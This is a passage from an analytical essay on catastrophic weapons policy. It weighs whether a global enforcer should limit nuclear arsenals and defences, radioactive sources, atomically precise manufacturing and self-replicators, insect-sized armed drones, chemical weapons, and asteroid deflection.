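The second problem concerns governments that already have the material. The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's annual survey. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and Russia and the United States held 83% of these. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

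The global total of nuclear warheads is far below its Cold War peak of about 70,000 in 1986, but the decline is probably ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that military stockpiles were about 130 warheads larger than a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. In March 2026 France ordered an increase in its warheads and said it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

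MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an industrial explosion could multiply these numbers. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and stockpiles that grew as fast would reach nearly 10 million warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that arsenals much larger than today's could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, but that today's are unlikely to. Lili Xia and colleagues, however, estimated in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. If they are right, existing arsenals can do several times the damage that Bostrom's definition of devastation requires.

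The number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, even though the world economy has grown much larger, so industrial capacity alone does not determine how many a state builds. Governments stopped building up their arsenals because they saw little use for more warheads. They would need a new reason to start again, and better defences could provide one.

### When a shield makes war more likely

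Nuclear powers deter attack by being able to retaliate. Bostrom recounts that before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The danger eased once both superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack. Missile submarines helped most, because neither side could expect to find and sink them all at once.

Better submarine tracking would let an attacker destroy more of these weapons before launch, and better missile defence would stop more of the rest in flight. If a state has W warheads, a first strike destroys a share d of them, and missile defence stops a share i of those that survive, then W × (1 − d) × (1 − i) reach their targets. The table uses invented shares for a state with 1,000 warheads.

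| Share destroyed in first strike | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads that get through | Arsenal needed for 100 to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 500 | 200 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 0% | 50 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

A shield that stops 90% of warheads gives little protection against a surprise attack with 1,000 warheads, because 100 would still arrive. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 95% of the enemy's 1,000 warheads, only 50 are left to retaliate with, and only 5 of those get through. An imperfect shield is therefore much more useful to an aggressor than to a victim. This is a Type-2a vulnerability in which a defensive technology creates an incentive to attack.

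The last column shows why defences could set off the arms race that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. A state that wants to be sure of landing 100 warheads needs 200 in the first case and 20,000 in the fourth. With automated factories, it could build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a state that expects its rival to complete an effective shield may feel pressure to attack before the shield is finished.

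The Trump administration is already planning a large missile defence system, Golden Dome, which SIPRI reports is estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. Nobody has shown that it would stop a large attack, but rivals have to plan for what it might become, and they may start building more weapons in response long before it works.

The case for such systems is that they could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads, so a modest missile defense could block most of a North Korean attack while hardly affecting Russia's ability to retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to a small number of interceptors, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

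Submarine tracking may be the more worrying of the two, because an attacker could develop it in secret. Generous and colleagues suggest that AI might solve undersea detection by brute force, because the problem is well defined and solutions are easy to check. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising but unlikely idea for breaking a code, whereas AI systems could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. The comparison is less convincing for submarines, because a navy has to test a detection method at sea against submarines that are trying to hide, while a computer can check a code-breaking method in moments.

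If someone did succeed, the alternatives to submarines have drawbacks. Bostrom describes how the United States once kept nuclear bombers in the air constantly, which was expensive and raised the risk of an accident. Large numbers of missiles in hardened silos can survive an attack, but they threaten the other side with a first strike. Mobile launchers on land are harder to hit, though better surveillance could expose them too. Replacing submarines would also take time. Work on the first submarine in America's new class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could disarm the country, though they admit this could start a destabilizing arms race.

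### Why limits are safer than immediate abolition

Existing treaties would do little to slow such a race. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI also complains that secrecy is growing and that nuclear powers hardly talk to each other.

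State arsenals do badly on three of the five questions. A large war could devastate civilization. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, but the Cold War estimate discussed earlier suggests that a government is far more likely to use them than a randomly chosen person would be. Some defences also increase the danger.

Policing nuclear weapons is technically manageable because warheads and fissile material can be counted, but it is politically the hardest task because the enforcer would have to overrule the most powerful states in the world. Building an enforcer could provoke the war it was meant to prevent, since a state about to lose its deterrent might be tempted to strike first, just as it might if a rival had nearly finished a missile shield. The main nuclear powers would need to take part from the beginning.

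A ban on nuclear weapons would give up the benefit of deterrence, which may have kept the great powers from fighting one another since 1945. An authority that stops invasions, like Neyman's night watchman, could replace deterrence, but governments would want to see it work before they gave up their weapons. Some people might also want states to keep a few weapons as protection against the enforcer itself.

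Beginning with limits rather than abolition would also make hidden warheads less dangerous. If inspectors missed 1% of today's warheads, about 120 would remain hidden. If all other countries had disarmed, a government with 20 secret warheads could threaten everyone. If each nuclear power openly kept 200, those 20 would enlarge one country's arsenal by only a tenth.

The prohibition list should therefore cap warheads at a number too small to devastate civilization and ban the production of new weapons material. While national arsenals remain, it should also restrict national missile defences and systems for tracking missile submarines. The enforcer could lower the caps as inspections improved. A missile defence that the enforcer ran on behalf of every country would not tempt any of them to attack, but it would give the enforcer even more power, and a fault or hostile takeover could leave every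 country exposed at once.

### What happened in Goiânia

Radiological devices, or "dirty bombs", are much less dangerous than either of these. No one has carried out a successful large attack with one, so the best evidence comes from accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency described the most instructive accident in its 1988 report *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia*.

A private clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved to new premises and left behind a radiotherapy machine containing radioactive caesium. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap took part of the machine and sold it to a junkyard. The material glowed blue, and people passed pieces around among family and friends. It took more than two weeks for anyone to recognize what it was.

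Four people died. Officials checked about 112,000 people for contamination and found it on 249. They found significant contamination in 85 houses and demolished seven. The clean-up produced about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

A deliberate attack could be worse than the Goiânia accident, but official assessments do not expect one to cause mass death. In a public fact sheet, the US nuclear regulator calls dirty bombs weapons of "mass disruption" and says most would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2019 that an attack could cause billions of dollars in losses and hundreds of deaths from the evacuation.

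Unlike a pathogen, radioactive material does not multiply, and it becomes diluted as it spreads, so the same quantity can give a few people large doses or many people small ones. Instruments detect it easily, and people can leave the area. The lasting harms are the cleaning or abandonment of buildings, lost business and fear. In Goiânia, for every contaminated person, hundreds of others needed reassurance.

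If each attack killed 500 people, it would take 2.4 million attacks to kill 15% of the world's population. To meet the economic half of Bostrom's threshold, attackers would have to halve world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year, for more than a decade. Even if each attack did $30 billion of economic damage, which is a high figure, that would take about 2,000 successful attacks a year.

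### Leaving radioactive sources to national police

More people could carry out a radiological attack than could build a nuclear explosive, because hospitals and factories around the world use strong radioactive sources. AI would probably not increase their number much, because expertise is not the main barrier. Scrap collectors in Goiânia spread radioactive contamination by accident. Many people have had the opportunity for decades, so the lack of successful attacks suggests that few want to carry one out, or that the police usually stop those who do.

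A worldwide ban on strong radioactive sources would deprive patients of cancer treatment, especially in countries where the electricity supply is too unreliable for the alternatives. Ordinary regulation would do much less harm. Governments can license owners, keep a register of every dangerous source and check buyers' licences with the authority that issued them. They can also make owners pay in advance for disposal, which would remove the temptation to abandon old machines. Hospitals can replace the sources with X-ray machines or particle accelerators where these can do the same work.

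Some national regulators will do this badly, and a city may one day suffer an expensive and frightening attack as a result. Richer countries could reduce that risk by paying to collect abandoned radioactive sources. But radiological devices do not belong on the enforcer's list, because the harm would be local and would not justify a worldwide authority with the power to inspect every hospital.

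## Atomically precise manufacturing

Nobody has developed atomically precise manufacturing (APM), and some scientists doubt that anyone can. Most of what it would make is useful or harmless, whereas nuclear weapons certainly work and have few peaceful uses.

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in two different books. *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and copy themselves. *Nanosystems* (1992) made a narrower and more careful case for factories whose microscopic machinery stays in place. People often confuse the two proposals, but an argument against one may not apply to the other.

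### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler summarized the later design in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*. A nanofactory would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Tiny devices would carry these molecules along like parts on a conveyor belt and press them together in exact positions, where they would react. Larger devices would join the results into larger pieces, and so on up to a finished object. A data file would specify the design, as with a 3D printer.

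If parts 1 nanometre apart move at 10 centimetres a second, each device can carry out 100 million reactions a second. Drexler conservatively assumed 1 million, and calculated that a factory about a metre across could still make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. *Nanosystems* proposes machines that make a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

The power supply would limit this growth. By one of Drexler's estimates, such chemistry would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram built. At that rate, making a kilogram in three hours would take about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes use. If the metre-sized factory weighed a tonne, copying it in 1,000 seconds would take 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

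### Whether it is possible

Living cells contain molecular machines that build proteins one unit at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as proof that some kinds of APM are possible. But cells work in water and make soft materials, and the dispute is about whether machines could do something similar with hard, dry materials such as diamond.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought molecular assemblers could not work. Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, presents his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine placing single atoms would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without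 being held.

Smalley then argued that precise chemistry requires something like an enzyme, which surrounds the reacting molecules and guides them. Enzymes need water, he said, so a machine that used them could not make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern industry. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that exact positioning would do much of what an enzyme does, by lining molecules up correctly and keeping them away from anything else they might react with. Smalley expected the reactions that would work this way to form "a very, very short list".

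Drexler was right about the fingers, but Smalley's last point is a good one. The range of products a nanofactory could make depends on how many reactions work reliably, and neither man could settle that by argument. None of the five specialists consulted for Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only a couple of pages, which seem to be mainly about the assemblers of 1986. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review requested by the US Congress, looked more closely. It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems.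 Calculations showing that a structure would be stable also do not show how to build it.

Error rates matter because large objects have so many parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a device with 1,000 parts has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. The chance falls to 37% with a million parts and about 0.005% with ten million. Drexler proposes including spare parts so that a few faults do no harm, as engineers do in other complex machines. That is reasonable in principle, but someone would have to show that it works at this scale.

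### Laboratory work and AI design

The "hard" route, one of two main routes towards APM, uses a very sharp probe to move or remove single atoms on a surface. In 2004 Australian researchers used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. By the end of 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing had built an 11-qubit quantum processor from phosphorus atoms placed in much the same way. This is an advance in precision, but the method is still far slower than factory production.

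In 2006, the National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, around 2046. Eight halvings would shrink the 90-nanometre features of 2006 to about 0.35 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it applies to patterns on flat chips, not whole objects.

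Drexler prefers the "soft" route, which starts with proteins and DNA that fold themselves into shape. These would form a simple molecular printer that works in liquid. The printer would help build stiffer machines and eventually dry factories. AI has already helped a great deal with the first step. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and in early 2025 his laboratory reported AI-designed enzymes that carry out a multistep reaction.

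AI may help less with the later steps. According to Drexler, soft machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while hard machines are easy to design but so far no one can make them. Better design software mainly solves the problem of designing soft machines. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, said it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, although he could not rule it out.

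*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as still in its early stages, with much of its literature old and speculative. Investment is also small, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. In 2015 Drexler thought a well-organized project might produce nanofactories within ten years, though he did not expect this to happen. Nobody organized such a project, so the lack of nanofactories ten years later is little evidence of whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible. AI systems that did a century of research in a decade might organize one.

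### Grey goo

*Engines of Creation* warned that tough, self-copying machines could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this grey goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to calculate how fast it could happen.

Freitas estimates that the smallest machine able to live off plants and animals would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Without physical limits or interruptions, growth from one such machine would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. Wind would take roughly a month to spread the machines around the world from a single place, but someone could release them in many places at once.

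Heat is a much tighter limit. Building replicators releases energy, and if they multiply too quickly, they burn or boil the living matter they feed on. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when most of the heat is released. That time depends on how much waste heat the machines produce and how hot the planet gets.

| Heat released per kilogram built | Last doubling if Earth warms by about 4°C | Last doubling if Earth's surface reaches 100°C |
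|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas considers the first row the most realistic, and concludes that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Satellites could spot faster ones by their heat. Very slow ones might escape notice from space, but people could also find them by sampling soil and water. They would take many years, during which living things would partly grow back.

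Freitas's figure of 20 months is probably too long. He appears to count 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, but only the carbon, about 23% of the total, could become replicators. If we count only the finished machines, the process takes about five months at the same warming, which is still a useful amount of warning time. Energy efficiency is a bigger uncertainty. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules per kilogram may be possible in theory, which would cut the warning time to hours, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

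Freitas also considers replicators that float in the air and build themselves from its gases, a scenario more worrying than his summary suggests. They would run on sunlight, so they would not add heat. In his calculation, they block out the sun within two days. Present instruments can detect a 1% dimming, but that would come only 3.5 hours before the sun was completely blocked. Even detecting the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would leave only about 14 hours to respond. Such machines would be very difficult to design, since air contains few of the elements that Drexler's designs use.

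Freitas proposes having defensive robots ready in advance. One fleet, weighing about 88,000 tonnes and stored at a million sites, would sweep the atmosphere with microscopic nets. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed Hal Finney's complaint that another of Freitas's defences, robots that check every cell on the planet, would be far more sophisticated than the threat. By the time anyone could build them, the goo could have destroyed the world "ten times over". Bradbury (2000) replied in the same discussion that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. This addresses the complaint about detection, but finding the replicators would achieve little if nobody could yet destroy them.

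Grey goo is unlikely to happen by accident. A machine that can find its own food, digest it and survive outdoors needs many abilities that have no use in a factory, so somebody would have to add them on purpose.

### Why factories may be the greater danger

In a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that people should worry less about free-living replicators than about weapons made in nanofactories. Useful manufacturing does not need such replicators, which would be difficult to build and have little practical value. A nanofactory can make parts for another nanofactory while both stay fixed in place, unable to feed on natural materials or evolve. Factory-made weapons would be easier to build than replicators, and armies would pay for them.

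The argument is convincing for armies and companies, which want products they can control, but less so for the apocalyptic residual. Phoenix himself has said that someone will probably try to make grey goo eventually. But even those people would probably find a factory-made weapon easier, so the factories would be the earlier concern.

A general-purpose factory would make most weapons easier to obtain at the same time. In the formula N × m × s, it would raise both the number of people able to attack and their chance of success. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. MacAskill and Moorhouse list mirror bacteria as another possible product. If the estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram is right, a home factory running on a steady 10 kilowatts could make about three tonnes of products a year.

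A nanofactory could rearrange atoms but not turn one element into another. It could make centrifuges for enriching uranium but not the uranium itself, which inspectors could still account for. It would also need a design for whatever it made. An owner without one would depend on an AI system or a stolen file, and an enforcer could try to control both.

Phoenix suggested that APM might also start an arms race, or that one country might use force to stop another from getting it. If factories double every three months, a country with a one-year lead has 16 times as many as a rival that started with the same number. A government that expected this might attack before the gap grew, which makes APM a possible Type-2a vulnerability as well as a Type-1.

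The effect on computing could matter most to an enforcer. Drexler conservatively estimates that APM would cut the power needed for a given amount of computing about a millionfold. A data centre that now uses a gigawatt would then need a kilowatt, and could fit in a cupboard. An enforcer that prevented rival AI systems by watching large data centres would lose its best point of control.

### Three ways to restrict it

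**Banning the whole technology** would give up enormous benefits if Drexler is right. He expects computers small enough to work inside a human cell and respond to what they find there, which could transform medicine. He also expects cheap solar cells, much stronger materials, and manufacturing from local materials in places with no industry. Some of these benefits would save lives, so a ban would do more harm the longer it lasted.

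A total ban would also be hard to define. The National Research Council found no clear line between molecular self-assembly, which factories already use, and more complex manufacturing. A ban broad enough to stop every route to APM would affect protein design, DNA research and chip-making.

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle make a different objection in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They argue that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mostly slow down responsible groups working on defences. The claim that a ban would fail is much weaker if an enforcer can stop everyone, but a ban would still slow work on any defences that the enforcer fails to develop itself.

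**Banning free-living replicators.** Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves, with exemptions for ordinary biology and computer simulations. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took a similar position in safety guidelines that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces to a series of workshops ending in 2000. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to ban such machines.

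Society would lose very little from this ban, because production can grow exponentially without independent machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one method in which a robotic arm on a surface builds another arm, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surface is full. The arms need ready-made parts, power and instructions from outside, so cutting off any of these stops the growth. Medical devices would not need to reproduce in the patient either, because a factory could make them.

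The weakness of this option is that it leaves general-purpose factories legal, and they may be the greater danger.

**Allowing only restricted factories.** In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder proposed a sealed, centrally controlled nanofactory that people everywhere could use. Drexler similarly suggested factories that can make only a narrow range of products, a range their makers could carefully widen over time. People would keep most of the benefits in medicine, energy and computing, but would wait longer for new products.

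The restriction should be built into the machinery as well as the software. Suppose a billion households own factories, and each year one owner in a million finds a way round the controls. That would produce 1,000 unrestricted factories a year, each able to make more factories. If the controls were only software, one successful method could spread online to everyone. Drexler argues that a factory without the right tools would be very hard to convert, because making those tools would require a general-purpose factory. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until such factories exist.

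Someone would also have to approve the products. If most goods came from nanofactories, an authority that approved designs would control most of the world economy, which is far more power than a night watchman needs. It could refuse designs for political reasons or to protect existing businesses. It would be better for national regulators to approve ordinary products and for the enforcer to check only that no factory could make banned weapons or an unrestricted factory. That line would be hard to draw, since many harmless parts can also go into weapons.

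### Who would have the defences first

APM could supply many of the defences that earlier technologies lack. Nanofactories would largely remove Snyder-Beattie's worry that manufacturing would lag behind weapon design. Making eight billion 200-gram respirators at 100 megajoules a kilogram would take about 44 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.15% of the world's annual electricity generation. Filters and sensors could be just as easy to make, although people would still have to install them.

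Freitas lists three advantages that defenders have against replicators. Defenders can prepare large numbers of machines in advance, their machines do not have to use resources to copy themselves, and breaking a complex device is easier than building one. But he points out that if the replicators multiply quietly and then attack all at once, only advance preparation remains a full advantage. Defenders therefore need the technology well before attackers get it.

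Whoever built the first nanofactories would have that head start and could use it as easily for conquest as for protection. Drexler recommends that countries develop APM together and openly, so that none has to fear that another is secretly ahead. An enforcer could require this. It could keep the first unrestricted factories at a few sites with inspectors from many countries, and use them to build defences before anyone else received even a restricted model. If the enforcer kept the factories to itself, it would be safer from rivals, but nobody could resist it if it went wrong.

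There should be some time to arrange this. Most of the people Open Philanthropy spoke to thought that close observers were very unlikely to be surprised by dangerous progress, unless a government ran a secret project. AI could shorten the warning time, and it could make a secret project easier by replacing hundreds of scientists who might reveal it.

### Applying the five questions

Free-living replicators, machines built to feed and copy themselves outdoors, could do more harm than anything else on the list, because in the worst case almost nothing would survive. Nobody can make them now, and perhaps nobody ever will. Defences would require mature APM and a great deal of preparation. The machines would have little legitimate use, so a ban would lose almost nothing and police could recognize them, though a small secret laboratory might be hard to find. An enforcer should therefore ban them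 permanently, including any that don't live off plants and animals.

Unrestricted nanofactories are as dangerous as the worst thing they can make, and there might be no defence against some of their products. Their raw materials are everywhere, as with Bostrom's "easy nukes". But nanofactories would be scarce at first, and making one would require either a long research programme or another nanofactory. The enforcer could control them while there were only a few. Once they were common enough for almost anyone to own one, it would probably have to search homes.

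The enforcer should therefore prohibit unrestricted nanofactories outside inspected sites but allow restricted ones. This rule should take effect only when someone demonstrates a machine that can make most of its own parts from simple chemicals. Until then, research should stay legal, and the enforcer should only monitor it.

Nearly all of this is speculative. Unlike the case against mirror bacteria, which rests on experiments with real molecules, the case against nanofactories rests on calculations about machines that nobody knows how to build, so Hanson's caution about extreme scenarios applies. If governments had banned the whole field when Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, they might have held back 25 years of work on proteins and chips to prevent a danger that has still not appeared. The replicator ban is worth having even on weak evidence because it would sacrifice so little, but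 a ban on APM as a whole would need much better evidence than anyone has now.

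## Small armed drones, chemical weapons and diverted asteroids

Lists of catastrophic weapons often include swarms of tiny drones, chemical weapons and asteroids steered at Earth. All three could in theory kill a great many people, but none clearly belongs on the enforcer's permanent list.

### A drone for everyone in one hangar

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, so somebody might build such a swarm quickly and secretly. They allow each drone 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, but mistakenly count this as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, their example hangar would hold about 8.1 billion drones packed without gaps, which is still nearly one for every person.

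The claim about volume is therefore roughly right, but storage is the easy part. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that can hover, steer around obstacles and land on a sunflower using its own sensors. Its flights lasted at most 30 seconds. The robot has no battery, so the roughly 2 watts it needs to hover came from an external source. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams.

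A gram of good lithium battery stores about 900 joules, enough to fly the heavier robot for less than four minutes if it needed 4 watts. At the highest speed in these experiments, 68 centimetres a second, it would cover about 150 metres, so attackers would have to carry the drones close to their victims. This limit may not last. Bees fly for kilometres on sugar, which holds nearly 20 times as much energy per gram as a battery, so a much better machine is physically possible.

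Manufacturing is another obstacle. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, while at war. At that rate, making 8.1 billion drones would take 81,000 years. If production doubled every year, it would take about 16 years, and if it doubled every three months, less than five. The industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would therefore matter far more than the size of the hangar.

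Drones also do not multiply after release. If each could kill one person and one in ten succeeded, it would take 12 billion drones to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Closed windows, insect screens, wind and rain would stop some of them.

### The cost of stopping drones in recent wars

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that drones may favour attackers, because a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. The war in Ukraine partly supports this. Russia can build a Shahed attack drone for as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile to shoot it down costs over $3 million. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. President Zelenskyy put their success rate at over 60%, which implies a cost of at most about $8,000 for each drone destroyed.

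Other figures from C4ISRNET are less favorable to interceptors. In February 2026, interceptors flew about 6,300 missions and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, each drone destroyed cost between $13,000 and $21,000. That is still less than the cost of a Shahed, but about a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam and plywood decoys, which are presumably much cheaper.

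Russia and Ukraine have each kept adapting. Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Russia also used faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine was stopping only 55% of those in September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By early December it was stopping 80%, although Ukraine's commander-in-chief called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). These are Ukrainian wartime figures, and the real rates may be lower.

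A high interception rate does not necessarily deter an attacker. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* notes that Russia has often accepted losing more than 75% of its drones. But comparing the cost of each shot can make defence look worse than it is. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* points out that air defences also keep away bombers that would otherwise attack.

Countries do not automatically learn from one another. In a war in early 2026, the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days before asking Ukraine for help, Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*.

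This doesn't suggest that attackers have a permanent advantage. But the war in Ukraine is weak evidence about microdrones. A Shahed is several metres long, yet a Ukrainian drone commander quoted by C4ISRNET said his unit most needed better radar. An insect-sized drone would be far harder to detect.

### The machine and the AI that steers it

Without AI, a swarm of a billion drones would need a billion pilots. The same commander said his pilots mostly steer by hand because the AI features sometimes fail. The sunflower robot could keep itself steady, but a person steered it with a joystick.

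It is difficult to put a more capable AI on a small drone because flying uses nearly all the power. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that motors use 95% of the energy in drones weighing about 30 grams, and any power spent on navigation shortens the flight. An AI on the ground could send instructions by radio instead, but defenders can jam the signal.

Anyone drafting a ban on small armed drones should consider the hardware and the software separately. A lethal drone might look almost the same as one built to pollinate crops or search collapsed buildings. The steering software is a better target, but it is easy to copy. A small program that could reliably find and kill people might turn millions of ordinary drones into weapons, and an enforcer that watched only the most powerful AI systems could miss it.

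A drone swarm too small to devastate civilization could still overthrow a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch very quickly. Such an army could also threaten the enforcer. The best rule is probably a cap on how many autonomous lethal drones anyone may own, like the cap on warheads. It would take effect when factories can make these drones by the hundred million. Banning all small drones would mean losing a useful technology to prevent a weapon that nobody can build yet.

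### Why chemical weapons do not need an enforcer

Like radioactive material, a chemical agent does not multiply, so harming ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much. With a contagious disease, the starting quantity hardly matters. If infections double every three days, starting with ten times as many cases only brings the epidemic forward by about ten days.

In the First World War, armies used more than 100,000 tonnes of poison gas, which killed about 90,000 people. At that rate, killing 1.2 billion people would take over a billion tonnes. Modern agents are far more poisonous, so less would be needed today. But Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people in a crowded, enclosed place. Even if attackers with AI advice killed a hundred times as many people per attack, they would need more than 850,000 attacks to reach the 1.2 billion threshold.

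Chemical weapons are also already banned under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and includes nearly every country. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. The treaty does not always work. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. These attacks were terrible crimes, but they were local, and preventing them would not justify giving a worldwide authority power over every factory that makes fertilizer, plastics or medicines.

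An enforcer might have to intervene if automated industry let a government make millions of tonnes of chemical weapons. Production on that scale would be hard to hide.

### The asteroid dilemma

An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide could end agriculture and kill more than a billion people. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, nevertheless argued against preparing to deflect one. Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect a harmless one towards it. They thought the second would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. A complete catalogue of asteroids, needed for protection, would also help an attacker find a suitable one.

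Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilization-disrupting impact at about one in 5,000 per century, or one in 500,000 a year. If ten governments could redirect asteroids, misuse would match that natural risk once each had a one-in-5-million chance per year of causing such an impact. Bostrom cites an estimate of nuclear risk that is 40,000 times higher, about 0.8% a year for each superpower. Governments are surely much less likely to aim an asteroid at their own planet than to fight a nuclear war, but even if they were thousands of times less likely to do so, misuse would still be a greater risk than natural impacts.

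Sagan and Ostro advised finding the asteroids first and building the means of deflection only when one threatened Earth, since there would probably be decades of warning. Comets, which may account for a quarter of the danger, are the main exception because some would arrive with only a few months' warning.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that the danger of someone misusing asteroid deflection is overstated. Steering an asteroid into a small target is harder than making it miss Earth. The weapon would take months to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and it might destroy the attacker too. Even people who wanted to kill everybody would have cheaper methods.

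These are good reasons to think such an attack unlikely for now. But a defender can push an asteroid away again only if somebody has already built the technology that Sagan and Ostro wanted to postpone. NASA has already taken the first step toward that technology by deliberately changing an asteroid's orbit in a 2022 test.

A post-AI economy could make the problem worse, because many more people could redirect an asteroid if mining companies moved them routinely. Founders Pledge also describes political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that people living on Mars could bombard Earth without harming themselves. It replies that a civilization with that much energy would have better weapons, such as powerful beams that reach their targets almost instantly. That may be true, but companies could also cause a disaster by accident. But cheap space industry would let people build a deflection mission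 quickly, so they would lose even less by waiting.

Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic at present" to restrict the technology to the United Nations. An enforcer would make such control possible. It could ban changing the path of any asteroid more than about 100 metres wide without approval and a published route, which telescopes could check. Mining could continue, and the rule could take effect only once there is an industry to regulate. For space law in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

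### Weapons nobody has discovered

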